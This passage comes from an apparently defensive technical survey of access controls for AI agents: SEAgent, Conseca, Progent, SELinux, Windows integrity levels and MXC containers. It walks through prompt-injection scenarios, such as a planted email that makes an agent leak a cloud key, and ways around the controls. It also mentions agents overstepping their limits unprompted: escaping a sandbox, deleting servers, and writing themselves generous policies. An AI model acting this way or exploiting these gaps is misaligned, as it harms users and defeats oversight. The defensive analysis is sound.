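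The AgentDojo test measured only attacks, not how many of the users' tasks the agent could still finish. This matters because similar checks roughly halved the number of tasks an ordinary agent loop completed in the FIDES tests.

Ji and Wu measured usefulness on API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. With each conversation condensed into one request, SEAgent made more correct tool calls than the unprotected agent on tasks with one tool (75% against 70%) and with three or more (68% against 63%), but fewer on tasks with two (71% against 79%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which involved looking something up on Wikipedia and then trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and Wu suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then put instructions there and the main rule would not apply to them.

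Average correctness was 68% with the original conversations and the memory component switched on, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. Ji and Wu call the difference modest, but correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%.

The AWS benchmark tested teams of agents, nine planning trips and five arranging mortgages. Overall success rose from 72% to 74% for travel and from 52% to 63% for mortgages, and SEAgent used roughly a third fewer tokens because it carried less history forward. Checking the rules took an average of 6 milliseconds or less. But a language model simulated the benchmark's tools, which lacked the detail needed to label them, so Ji and Wu ran the system without enforcing any rules. The results therefore measure SEAgent's overhead and its memory component, not how well it protects against attacks or how often it wrongly blocks tasks.

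All the results depend on the labels, which OpenAI's o1 model proposed and people corrected. On the InjecAgent tools, the model and the human labelers agreed well overall but less well on sensitivity, where their agreement score was 0.77 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The model rated a web-browsing tool low in sensitivity, while the people rated it moderate. With the lower label, the main rule would never have blocked that tool.

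A shell is especially hard to label because one tool can do almost anything. Ji and Wu label the terminal as local, and their main rule covers only external sources. If the developer's agent uses a shell command to download a web page, the rule doesn't match, and instructions on the page could lead the agent to change files. SEAgent's rules can also search a tool's arguments for patterns, but a pattern can miss a shell command because there are many ways to write it. The kernel policy handles this case better because it confines the command to `agent_t` however it is written. A laptop agent with a shell and a mailbox needs both kernel and tool-call rules.

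### When nobody has attacked the agent

SEAgent assumes that its tools come from a trusted source. It relies on each tool's label, so it would treat a tool labeled "read" as read-only even if the tool also deleted what it read. Running each tool as a separate process in its own kernel domain would at least limit the files and connections it could use.

Ji and Wu also assume that agents exceed their rights only when hostile outside input prompts them to. Anthropic's report of Claude models that escaped a sandbox to finish a task shows that this isn't always true. Suppose the developer asks her agent to tidy up the project, and it tries to delete the company's test servers without having read any mail or web page. The graph contains only the user, a trusted agent and a trusted tool, so none of the four rules matches and SEAgent allows the deletion. It would also allow an agent to read the cloud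 key from a local file and post it through a web tool on its own initiative, because the rule on personal data covers only email.

The kernel policy would still protect the key, because its rules don't depend on the agent's reason for accessing it. The servers are harder to protect, since the agent would delete them through the broker and the kernel can't distinguish one cloud command from another.

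In SEAgent's rule language, a rule with no condition on the source could deny every server deletion or require the user's approval first. Refusing any call that no rule allows would be more thorough, and would amount to type enforcement for tools. Someone would then have to list every call that legitimate work requires, as SELinux's policy writers do for programs. An agent that legitimately needs to delete some servers could still delete the wrong ones unless the rules named the servers it may delete.

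## Who writes the policy, and how it goes wrong

A working SELinux policy for the developer's agent would have to list every library, temporary file, terminal and system service that the agent uses, and one missing line could stop the agent from starting. Policy writers usually find the missing lines by writing a draft, running the program, reading the log of refused accesses and adding rules until the program works. The example policy distributed with SELinux grew this way, according to *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy* (Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang, 2003).

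This process tends to grant too many permissions. Users complain when a missing permission breaks something, but few report an unnecessary one, which can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, calls for least privilege in its guidelines for policy authors, but also tells them that if a policy stops an application from working as its developers intended, users may report that as a bug in the rules.

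### More rules than anyone can read

By 2003 the example policy for version 2.4.19 of Linux had more than 50,000 statements. Jaeger and colleagues loaded it into Gokyo, their analysis tool, and counted over 700 subject types and attributes (an attribute is a named group of types), over 40,000 permissions, and over 100,000 explicit assignments of permissions to subject types. At a minute per statement, reading the policy once would take about 21 working weeks.

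Even checking every rule individually wouldn't be enough, because two rules that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. One rule might let a network program write to a configuration file, and another, thousands of lines away, might let a startup script read it. With 700 subject types, there are about 490,000 ordered pairs in which one program might influence another. Including routes through a third program brings the total to about 340 million.

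Jaeger and colleagues therefore used a program, Gokyo, to do the searching. They wanted to know whether the trusted computing base, the programs that the security of everything else depends on, was protected from the rest of a machine running a web server. They started with 12 subject types that they thought had to be trusted. Gokyo reported a conflict wherever a type outside this group could write something that a type inside it could read, a flow that Biba's rules forbid.

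Gokyo found too many conflicts to consider together, but resolving one never undid the resolution of another, so the researchers could work through them in small groups. For each conflict, they could trust the outside program as well, remove it from the system, have the trusted program check its input, or change the policy. Gokyo suggested a resolution, but the right choice often depended on facts that weren't in the policy. For example, the program that obtains a machine's network settings could write the file that lists the machine's name servers, and the kernel's domain could read that file. Gokyo suggested trusting the program, but the researchers removed it.

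By the end, the trusted group had grown from 12 types to 30, and the researchers had excluded 25 others. About half of the 30 were administrative programs that seldom run. Five kinds of untrusted input, including network traffic, still needed checks that nobody had written, and the trusted programs still had very broad access to files. At about the same time, another SELinux developer independently proposed a core policy of 40 files, aimed more at basic function than at security. It included only 17 of the 30 trusted types.

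Software can find every conflict of a given kind, which no human reader could do, but people still have to define the kind and decide how to handle each conflict. The `neverallow` line in the developer's policy is a small check of this sort that covers only direct access.

### Learning from denials

Administrators often use a tool to write the rules. In SELinux, they put the program's domain in permissive mode, in which the kernel allows every access but logs the ones it would have refused. They run the program through its normal work, use `audit2allow` to turn the log into `allow` rules, load these rules, and switch the domain to enforcing mode. AppArmor, another mandatory access control module for Linux, identifies files by path instead of by type. In its learning mode, the user reviews each access the program made and chooses whether to allow it in future.

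The log records which domain tried to do what to which type, but not why. Suppose the developer puts her agent in permissive mode on Monday to find out what it needs, and the stranger's email persuades it to print the cloud key. Permissive mode lets the agent read the key, and afterwards `audit2allow` adds this to the genuine rules:

```
allow agent_t secret_t:file read;
```

An agent that opened the key by mistake while looking for an error log would produce the same line. The developer's `neverallow` rule would make the compiler reject the resulting allow rule, but her `neverallow` rule protects only secrets. If the agent had deleted one of her documents, the resulting allow rule would compile and let the agent delete every file of the same type.

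Learning can also grant too few permissions. A program that never encountered a full disk during the trial may lack the permissions to handle one later. The log may also be incomplete, because policy authors commonly hide denials they consider harmless, as Gentoo's guidelines recommend.

### Thirty-nine users and a Trojan horse

*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested whether people can catch a bad rule in a list of suggestions. The researchers recruited 46 people, mainly from IT students, a Linux user group and a security association, and 39 finished. Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM in random order. With FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own system, the user says what a program is for, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and the software supplies the detailed rules.

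Participants had to use each system to confine a web browser and a Tetris game from an unauthenticated website. The researchers had turned the game into a Trojan horse that tried to reach passwords, system settings and private files.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced a policy on the browser | 7 of 31 | 25 of 38 | 35 of 39 |
| Browser still ran under that policy | 3 of 7 | 14 of 25 | 34 of 35 |
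| Enforced a policy on the game | 2 of 9 | 27 of 38 | 32 of 39 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 35 | 55 | 70 |
| Average time spent | 45 minutes | 29 minutes | 40 minutes |

The SELinux results cover fewer people because seven of its virtual machines froze at startup, apparently due to rules the participants had written. A policy that came with the system prevented 22 people from writing their own for the game, although it protected against none of the threats in the test. Because SELinux hid some denials, its logs often didn't show everything the browser needed, and participants who turned on full logging got a flood of unrelated messages.

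AppArmor was quickest partly because some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Schreuders and colleagues report that 74% of those who enforced an AppArmor policy let the game read the file of password hashes, and 68% gave it unrestricted network access. These percentages are more consistent with a total of all 38 AppArmor users than with the 27 who enforced a policy on the game, so they may include people who had no working policy. Those who noticed nothing suspicious included security professionals and Linux administrators.

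FBAC-LSM, the researchers' own system, did best on most measures, which is a reason for caution, although they didn't tell participants who had made it. Among people who confined the browser with both FBAC-LSM and AppArmor, the AppArmor policies were slightly tighter, but only 57% of them let the browser work. For the game, AppArmor policies left about 15 sensitive resources exposed on average, compared with six for FBAC-LSM policies.

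AppArmor and FBAC-LSM probably differed on the game because they build policies differently. AppArmor's learning mode started from what the Trojan horse had done and relied on the user to remove the bad parts, whereas FBAC-LSM started from what a game should need, before the game had run. Learning mode gave adequate protection when the program behaved well during the trial, as the browser did.

### Why an agent has no stable profile

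An ordinary mail server does much the same things every week, so a few weeks of logs cover most of its needs. A learned policy could also suit some agents, such as the designs Kim and colleagues describe, in which the developer fixes the workflow in advance. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns policies from records of an agent's runs and also checks the order of its steps. The paper reports that when smaller models ran the agents, their planning errors got into the records and made the policies worse, and it calls automatic policy generation the main remaining bottleneck.

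A general-purpose agent has a harder problem, because its needs change with each request. One fixed policy that lets the agent do all its jobs has to allow every action in Ji and Wu's minimal sets *T*_q:

⋃ *T*_q, taken over all requests *q*.

Like a Clark–Wilson triple, such a policy would let the agent pay invoices while it fixes the build. More logs don't help, since every new kind of task adds to what the policy permits. The alternative is to write a policy for each request. Nobody would do that by hand several times an hour, so researchers have used language models to write them.

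### Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a prototype from Google. A model receives each request along with the tools' documentation, example policies and whatever context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted context included the date, usernames, email addresses and the names of files and folders. The model doesn't see the contents of emails or files.

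For each command, the model outputs whether the agent may use it, a regular expression (a text pattern) that each argument must match, and a reason in English. Ordinary code then checks every command the agent proposes and, if it rejects one, returns the reason so that the agent can try something else. The developer can have the user approve the policy first, or have an expert audit it later.

In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, a user called Alice asks an agent to reply to urgent work email. The policy forbids deleting mail and allows sending it if the recipient's address matches a pattern containing `@work\.com`. The reason given in English is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses. But the pattern doesn't mark where the address ends, so it would also match `eve@work.com.example.net`. Someone who reviewed only the English would miss this. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest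 replacing regular expressions with a simpler language.

In tests on 20 file and email tasks using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an unrestricted agent completed 14 on average, and an agent using Conseca completed 12. An agent under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion did about as well (12.2), and one under a policy that forbade all changes completed none. The security test used a planted email asking the reader to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the task was to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. A single planted email can't show how well Conseca would resist varied attacks.

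Conseca also checks each action separately, so a policy that allows the agent to send one email also allows it to send a thousand. Because the policy can't change during the task, the model writing it has to predict what the agent will need, based on a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A model first writes JSON rules from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. "Forbid" rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

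After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result, so that text in the result can't influence it. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise it is an expansion. To find out which, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. An expansion has to wait for approval from the user or from a rule that the user has set.

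Suppose the developer's first policy on Monday covers her mail, the project folder and one branch on the hosting site. A colleague emails her that the fault is in a shared library, so the model proposes adding the library's folder. The stranger's email leads the model to propose adding the cloud key. The solver correctly classifies both as expansions, but it can't determine which the developer would want.

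Narrowing a policy can also cause harm. If a policy lets the agent message anyone, a poisoned tool result could cause the model to narrow the list of recipients to the attacker alone. The solver would accept this change because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker. The agent gains no new permissions, but it can no longer write to the right person.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of injected instructions, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agents and wrote the policies. Many of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed.

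In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore didn't stop anything, and the low attack rates came from the model writing sensible rules and ordinary code enforcing them. The first policy, without any updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings.

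No attacks succeeded when a human reviewed the first policy and each expansion. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never approve a malicious address, and many participants in the AppArmor test weren't that careful. The reviewer would at least have few decisions to make, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the policy when a tool result contains hostile text. The solver prevents this only if someone refuses the expansion. With automatic approval, Progent can make the same mistake as `audit2allow` and turn what an attacker wanted into a permission. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks aimed at the updates under automatic approval, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

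### Trusting a model to write the rules

Both systems are open to the objection that a model writes the controls, when mandatory controls exist because the model can't be relied on. Tsai and Bagdasarian answer that the model writes the policy before it sees any untrusted text, and ordinary code enforces it. This is a good answer to prompt injection, provided an attacker can't influence the trusted context. File names are a weak point, since a stranger can choose the name of an attachment that the agent later saves.

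It doesn't deal with honest mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured these for policies in Rego, a language for access rules. When a model wrote the code in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something were wrong. Some had no active rule forbidding the action. The ownership condition was missing from 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a record. Typically, a rule about "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. Policies with these errors can pass a syntax check, and a deterministic checker will enforce them as written. A single attempt is a low standard, though, and better procedures should reduce the errors.

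Several recent systems try to limit such mistakes:

- *ActGov* (2026) makes the model write in a small language of fixed facts, such as where an argument came from, and derive permissions only from the trusted task. Its instructions also forbid exceptions for particular test cases, which would improve benchmark scores without improving security.
- *Environment Steering* (2026) has a model write rules about where data may go. For a request to summarize one patient's visit, the model wrote a rule against mentioning other patients in the answer. The researchers corrected the first ten tasks' policies by hand and used some as examples for the rest. They acknowledge that the generated rules may still be too strict or too loose.
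- *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with scenarios written by someone else, and with deliberately altered rules to see whether the tests notice.

In *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), developers use a model to help write rules for each application in advance rather than at run time. The rules have conditions that depend on what the user is trying to do. Developers can audit the rules before release, which gives them time to find mistakes, but they have to anticipate users' purposes.

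The answer also doesn't cover a model with aims of its own, which could write itself a generous policy without reading any hostile email. Tsai and Bagdasarian assume an agent that makes mistakes but means well. Having a different model write the policy would help only if the two models didn't share the same fault. Malicious requests are also a problem, because both systems trust what the user types. A policy that followed the pasted prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise would have allowed the theft of the credentials.

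Progent also supports fixed rules, written by people, that no generated policy can override. An organization could use one to forbid any tool call that reads a credentials folder. This would have blocked the pasted prompt, as long as the rule covered every tool that could open the folder. The fixed rules are mandatory in the usual sense, whereas generated policies depend on what the user asks for and approves.

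The developer can divide her own policy in the same way. She can keep the SELinux rule she wrote to stop the agent from reading the cloud key, since no request should change it. She can let a model decide which branch and messages Monday's job needs. If the model gets that wrong, the agent may push to the wrong branch, but it still can't read the key.

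## Windows integrity levels and agent containers

Few people will ever write an SELinux policy for their agent, but a developer's Windows laptop already has a mandatory control that doesn't need one. Mandatory Integrity Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007, ranks programs and files by trustworthiness, much as Biba proposed. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* says one design goal was that neither administrators nor users should have to configure it. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* adds that no setting turns the checks off.

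### Two labels and one check

The levels are untrusted, low, medium, high and system. Most programs run at medium. Programs with administrator rights run at high, background services run at system, and a few programs that handle internet content run at low. Untrusted is for anonymous connections.

Windows stores a process's integrity level in its access token, which also records the account, groups and privileges the process runs with. It stores an object's level in the object's security descriptor, which contains two lists. The owner edits the discretionary list to choose who may use the object. The integrity label, which records the object's level, goes in the system list, where programs that edit ordinary permissions won't change it.

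Most files have no label, and Windows treats them as medium integrity. Giving every file its creator's level would have caused trouble for administrators who turned off User Account Control (UAC), which asks for approval before a program gets administrator rights. With UAC off, all their programs run at high integrity, so any documents they created would have been high too. After they turned UAC back on, their word processor would have run at medium and failed to open those documents.

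When a process requests access to an object, Windows compares the two levels before it looks at the ordinary permissions. Let *P*(*o*) be the kinds of access that the object's label denies to lower-ranked processes, which by default is only {write}. The most that process *s* can get is

- {read, write, execute}, if *i*(*s*) ≥ *i*(*o*);
- {read, write, execute} \ *P*(*o*), otherwise.

Windows then checks the discretionary access control list and grants only what both checks allow. A low-integrity process therefore can't change the developer's files, even though her account has full control of them.

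The default rule is no-write-up, and a label can also carry two optional rules, no-read-up and no-execute-up. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that Windows applies no-read-up to processes because their memory may hold passwords. A lower-integrity process can still terminate a higher-integrity one if ordinary permissions allow it. No-execute-up controls which programs may call COM components, the shared services that Windows applications use to call each other.

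Users have some control over the labels. A program that has permission to change a file's owner can lower the file's label. Raising a label above the program's own level takes a special privilege, which Windows gives to nobody by default. A medium-level agent could therefore lower the labels on the developer's files, making them accessible to low-level programs, but it couldn't give anything a high label.

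### Messages between windows

Windows programs also control each other by sending messages to each other's windows, for example to simulate a mouse click or fill in a text box. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) blocks most messages from a lower level to a higher one, so that a low process can't type commands into a medium one. It still allows messages that only read text.

UIPI limits which programs an agent can control by clicking and typing. An agent at medium integrity can control the developer's browser and mail program, which also run at medium, but not an installer running with administrator rights. Windows reports success even when it discards a message, so the agent may continue as if its click had worked.

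Programs at all levels still share the clipboard and the screen. A low-integrity program can draw over a higher-integrity program's window, and text it puts on the clipboard can end up wherever the user next pastes.

### Windows and Biba compared

Microsoft's designers knew the earlier models and decided not to implement any of them. The table compares their rules with two of Biba's policies.

| May a program… | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Windows |
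|---|---|---|---|
| write to something ranked higher? | No | No | No, by default |
| read something ranked lower? | No | Yes | Yes |
| keep its level after such a read? | Not applicable | No | Yes |
| read something ranked higher? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except process memory |
| call something ranked higher? | No | No | Often |

The last answer is "often" because most methods Windows programs use to call services ignore integrity levels. COM is stricter and refuses calls to a higher-integrity component unless that component's developer has allowed them.

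Microsoft gives two reasons for rejecting the low-water mark. One is self-revocation, which broke programs under LOMAC. The other is that low-integrity processes may be able to tamper with a demoted process and, through it, reach the files it still has open.

The result is close to Biba's ring policy. Microsoft assumed that programs handling untrusted data would either run at a low level or check the data first, but Windows enforces neither. Labels also don't follow data from one file to another. If a medium program reads a low file and saves a copy in an ordinary folder, the copy has no label, so Windows treats it as medium.

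### Monday's task at two levels

By default, the developer's agent runs at medium, like her other programs. She could start it at low instead.

| Step | Agent at medium | Agent at low |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stranger's email | Allowed | Allowed |
| Save the fix in the project | Allowed | **Blocked** |
| Delete her tax returns | Allowed | **Blocked** |
| Read the cloud key | Allowed | Allowed |
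| Post the key to a web address | Allowed | Allowed |

When an agent runs at medium integrity, the integrity check never blocks its access to the user's files, because they are also at medium. The check doesn't protect the operating system's files from the agent either. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista*, a blog post from before Vista's release, explains that those files have no integrity labels and that ordinary permissions protect them.

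At low integrity, the agent can't save the repair, but it can still steal the key. A low-integrity process can also connect to other network services as the current user, so the agent could sign in to some of the company's servers as the developer.

She could improve on this with two labels. A low label on the project folder, set so that everything inside inherits it, would let the agent save its work. A no-read-up rule on the cloud key would stop the agent from reading it. But she would need the same rule on everything else she wants to keep private, and Vista came with no graphical tool for managing labels.

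The low label on the project would also restrict programs that the agent compiles there. Windows gives a new process the level of the process that starts it or the level of the program file, whichever is lower. If the developer later runs one of the agent's programs from her own shell, it runs at low and can't change her other files. As with SELinux, a command such as `python build.py` bypasses this protection.

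### Protected Mode and its broker

Microsoft had a similar problem with Internet Explorer, which runs in the user's account and reads web pages written by strangers. Its designers tried to limit the damage an attacker could do, assuming the attacker had already taken over the browser. They decided against isolating it completely because people use it to upload their own pictures, and they open downloaded documents in other programs.

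Under Protected Mode, the browser displays pages and runs its extensions in a low-integrity process. That process can write only to a few folders labeled low, such as the one for temporary internet files. When the user clicks a link, a medium-integrity broker process checks the address and starts the low-integrity process. The broker also handles the few jobs that need more rights, such as saving a file where the user chooses or changing the browser's settings, and asks the user to confirm some of them. The browser opens sites on the trusted list in a medium-integrity process.

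An agent could work the same way, with the model's loop and its tools running at low integrity and a broker writing approved changes to the project. However, Protected Mode doesn't restrict reading, because its purpose is to stop a hijacked browser from installing software or damaging files. A hijacked agent could therefore read the cloud key without going through the broker.

### Not a security boundary

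In February 2007 Mark Russinovich of Microsoft wrote in *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* that neither Protected Mode nor UAC created a security boundary. He defined a boundary as a wall that code and data can't pass through unless a security policy authorizes it. There is a boundary between user accounts in separate sessions, but not between integrity levels, because programs at different levels share a desktop and a set of named objects.

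Sharing those names makes squatting attacks possible. A low-integrity program creates an area of shared memory under a name that a higher-integrity program will use, and puts hostile data there. If the higher program opens that memory without checking the contents, the attacker's code may run at the higher level. UAC has a simpler weakness. When an administrator approves a program, it runs at high integrity but in the same account as before, so medium-integrity programs can change settings and files that it will load.

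Microsoft treats a way through a security boundary as a bug. Integrity levels are not such a boundary, and Russinovich wrote that ways around them were therefore not security bugs, however easy they were to use. The levels were meant to get people and software used to running without administrator rights.

Russinovich had recommended an even weaker sandbox for Windows XP, on the grounds that malware authors hadn't bothered to write code to escape it. That reasoning doesn't carry over well to agents, because a capable model can look for a gap by itself, as the Claude models that escaped a sandbox did.

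### Administrator Protection

Microsoft has since tried to turn UAC's approval step into a real boundary. In January 2025, *Evolving the Windows User Model*, by a Microsoft employee writing as spoofy (2025), introduced Administrator Protection and described the feature's main priority as a strong boundary between ordinary and elevated programs.

The feature gives each administrator a second, hidden account with its own profile. When a program needs administrator rights, the user must approve the request with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then creates a token for the hidden account, gives it to that program alone and destroys it when the program ends. Because the elevated program uses a separate profile, a program at medium integrity can no longer plant settings for it to load.

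In its documentation, *Administrator protection*, Microsoft called the Windows feature of that name a security boundary and promised to fix any reported bugs. It released the feature in an optional update in October 2025, then withdrew it. The feature began rolling out again with an update on August 27, 2026, but the release notes, reposted as *KB5120998 Windows 11 Cumulative Update Preview*, say that it "is not classified as a formal security boundary". It is off by default. Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* describes the feature as really a third version of User Account Control, because it uses the same code to elevate programs.

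Separating the profiles also prevents elevated programs from using the network sign-ins from the user's normal session. Microsoft advises against the feature on machines that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers use. In replies to Brink's tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, one user reported that AMD and Logitech services triggered approval prompts at login, and another reported that an update had turned the feature on without permission.

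If the developer's agent tried to install a compiler, Administrator Protection would require her approval, which helps only if she checks what she is approving. The installer would then run without her network sign-ins. Neither measure protects the cloud key, which the agent can read without administrator rights.

### AppContainer

Ranking files by integrity level can't limit the agent's changes to the developer's project. Her project, tax returns and cloud key are all at medium integrity, so any level that lets the agent change the project also lets it change the tax returns and the key.

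AppContainer, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8 in 2012 for apps from its store, replaces the ranking with a list of what each app needs, such as internet access or the user's pictures. Each app has its own identity, and its developer declares the list. An app that hasn't declared internet access can't connect to the internet. Windows calls these declarations capabilities, although they are entries the system looks up, not references a program holds.

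For files, Windows makes two checks. The file's permissions must allow the user, and they must also allow either the app's identity, one of its capabilities or app containers in general. If *U* is what the user may do and *C* is what the container may do, the app gets only

*U* ∩ *C*.

The permissions on the developer's personal files normally allow her account but no container, so a program in an AppContainer can't open them unless someone grants it access. In Protected Mode, a program could read almost everything unless someone had restricted it.

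AppContainer resembles type enforcement, since each program has its own domain and unlisted access fails. But the grants are ordinary permissions, which the file's owner can change. A program running outside the container in the developer's account can therefore give the contained program access to more files, while the contained program can't do this itself. AppContainer also suits apps whose developers know in advance what access they will need, which isn't true of a coding agent.

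### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), Microsoft's system for agents, lets a developer declare these needs each time a program runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview on June 2, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported that MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October.

A developer writes a short policy, and MXC translates it into settings for whichever kind of container will run the code. In the June format, a policy for Monday's build could look like this:

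```
{
  version: '0.6.0-alpha',
  filesystem: {
    readonlyPaths:  ['C:\\Tools\\compiler'],
    readwritePaths: ['C:\\Users\\dev\\project']
  },
  network: { allowOutbound: false },
  timeoutMs: 600000
}
```

The policy allows the build to read the compiler, change the project and run for ten minutes. It doesn't list the cloud key or the tax returns, so the build can't open them. Other settings control the clipboard and the display.

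Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), gives an example with no attacker. A coding agent updating a website needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration to see how the site is deployed. It might edit the configuration as the quickest way to finish, and break the live site. MXC can make the configuration read-only, which blocks the edit regardless of the agent's reasoning. The agent can't change the policy, so it can't give itself more access.

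The protection covers only what runs inside the container. Developers can put the whole agent there, only its tools, or only the code it generates. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, uses MXC for the generated code. If the developer's agent did the same, a script it wrote couldn't open the cloud key, but a file-reading tool built into the agent could, because it would run outside the container.

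Putting the whole agent inside would close that gap, but the agent would then need a network connection to reach a hosted model and read the web. MXC's policies limit which files and destinations a program can use, but they don't track the data that moves between them. An agent allowed to read the server configuration and contact a website can therefore send the configuration to that website.

### Which container does the work

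The same policy can run on several kinds of container, which Microsoft's code repository calls backends. In June they stood as follows:

| Backend | What separates the code from the rest of the computer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | AppContainer, in the user's own session | Stable, default on Windows |
| Isolation session | A separate Windows session and account | Experimental |
| Windows Sandbox | A disposable copy of Windows in a virtual machine | Experimental |
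| MicroVM, Hyperlight | A very small virtual machine | Experimental |
| WSLC | A Linux container on Windows | Experimental |
| Bubblewrap, LXC | Linux's own isolation features | Stable |
| Seatbelt | The macOS sandbox | Experimental |

Origin, a research site, analyzed the source code and found that MXC turns a policy into AppContainer capabilities. It also found that MXC restricts the user interface with job objects, a Windows feature for limiting groups of processes. The default backend for agents on Windows thus relies on AppContainer, which Microsoft built for store apps.

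A process container starts quickly, which suits a coding agent that runs many short commands, but it shares the Windows kernel with everything else. A micro-VM puts the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, between the agent and that kernel. Microsoft listed micro-VMs on its roadmap in June, citing research showing that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes.

The preview had serious gaps. According to the repository, some of the generated policies were too permissive, and nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. On Windows, a policy couldn't exclude a path inside a permitted folder, so the developer couldn't give the agent access to her project folder without exposing any password file in it. Controls on outbound traffic didn't work on Windows either. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* singled out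 this gap because compromised agents often send data out. The October announcement lists network destinations among the things developers and administrators can restrict.

Companies will also want to set these policies centrally instead of leaving them to each developer. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported in October that Microsoft planned to let administrators manage process containers "soon" through Intune, its device management service.

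### An identity for the agent

If an agent runs in a developer's account, the laptop's logs record the agent's actions as hers. After an incident, nobody can easily tell whether she or the agent deleted a file. Microsoft wants to separate the agent's actions from the developer's, and the container determines how fully it can do so.

With session isolation, the agent gets its own Windows account, either a local one or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organizations. Windows records everything from that session under the agent's name, and an administrator can give the account fewer rights than the user has. The agent also gets its own clipboard and input, which integrity levels leave shared. This relies on the boundary between user accounts that Russinovich recommended in 2007 to people who valued security over convenience. The first release doesn't support interactive sessions,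 so an agent that works by clicking on a desktop can't use session isolation yet.

Coding agents will mostly stay in the user's session because they work with the user on the same files. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes tags on these agents' processes and tokens that show which actions came from the agent. The tags help investigators but don't reduce what an agent can do. Microsoft's October announcement says Entra will "soon" help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. In November, *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reported that the company was adding more identity and governance features for businesses.

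A separate Windows identity doesn't automatically extend to other companies' services. If the agent pushes Monday's fix with the developer's own credential, the code-hosting site will record the push as hers.

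## Application sandboxes, from phones to coding agents

Under ordinary Unix permissions, a program's rights depend on which user runs it. An application sandbox makes them depend on which program is running, so a game and a banking app on one phone have different rights even though the same person uses both. Each program then has its own row in Anderson's access table, which the developer's agent lacks. Phones and browsers have worked this way since about 2008, and coding agents have begun to do the same. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in October that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox.

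### An account for every app

Android isolates apps with the mechanism Unix uses to separate users. When someone installs an app, Android creates a new account for it, with a folder that other apps' accounts can't open. If the app needs the camera or the contacts list, it has to send a request to a system service. The kernel attaches the app's account number to the request, so the app can't forge its identity, and the service checks whether the user has given that app permission.

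On its own, this is still discretionary control. An app could make its files readable to every other app. An attacker who took over a system program running as root, the account that ordinary permissions don't restrict, could control most of the phone. Google therefore added SELinux underneath in 2013, and since Android 5.0 the kernel has enforced the SELinux policy on every process, including those running as root. Downloaded apps share a few domains, so the policy doesn't grow each time someone installs an app.

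Apple ties an app's rights to its program file. The developer lists the entitlements the app needs, such as permission to make network connections, and the list becomes part of the app's digital signature. Changing the list invalidates the signature, so a hijacked app can't give itself another entitlement.

On a Mac, the kernel component that enforces these limits is Seatbelt. It plugs into the same framework that FreeBSD uses for LOMAC, and it takes its rules from a profile. A profile for the developer's agent could start like this, though a working one would be longer:

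```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec file-read* (subpath "/usr"))
(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/project"))
```

The second line denies everything that no other rule allows. Seatbelt identifies files by path, as AppArmor does, so nobody has to label the files first. Every program that the confined program starts inherits the profile. Users can start a program under a profile without administrator rights, which makes Seatbelt convenient for coding agents.

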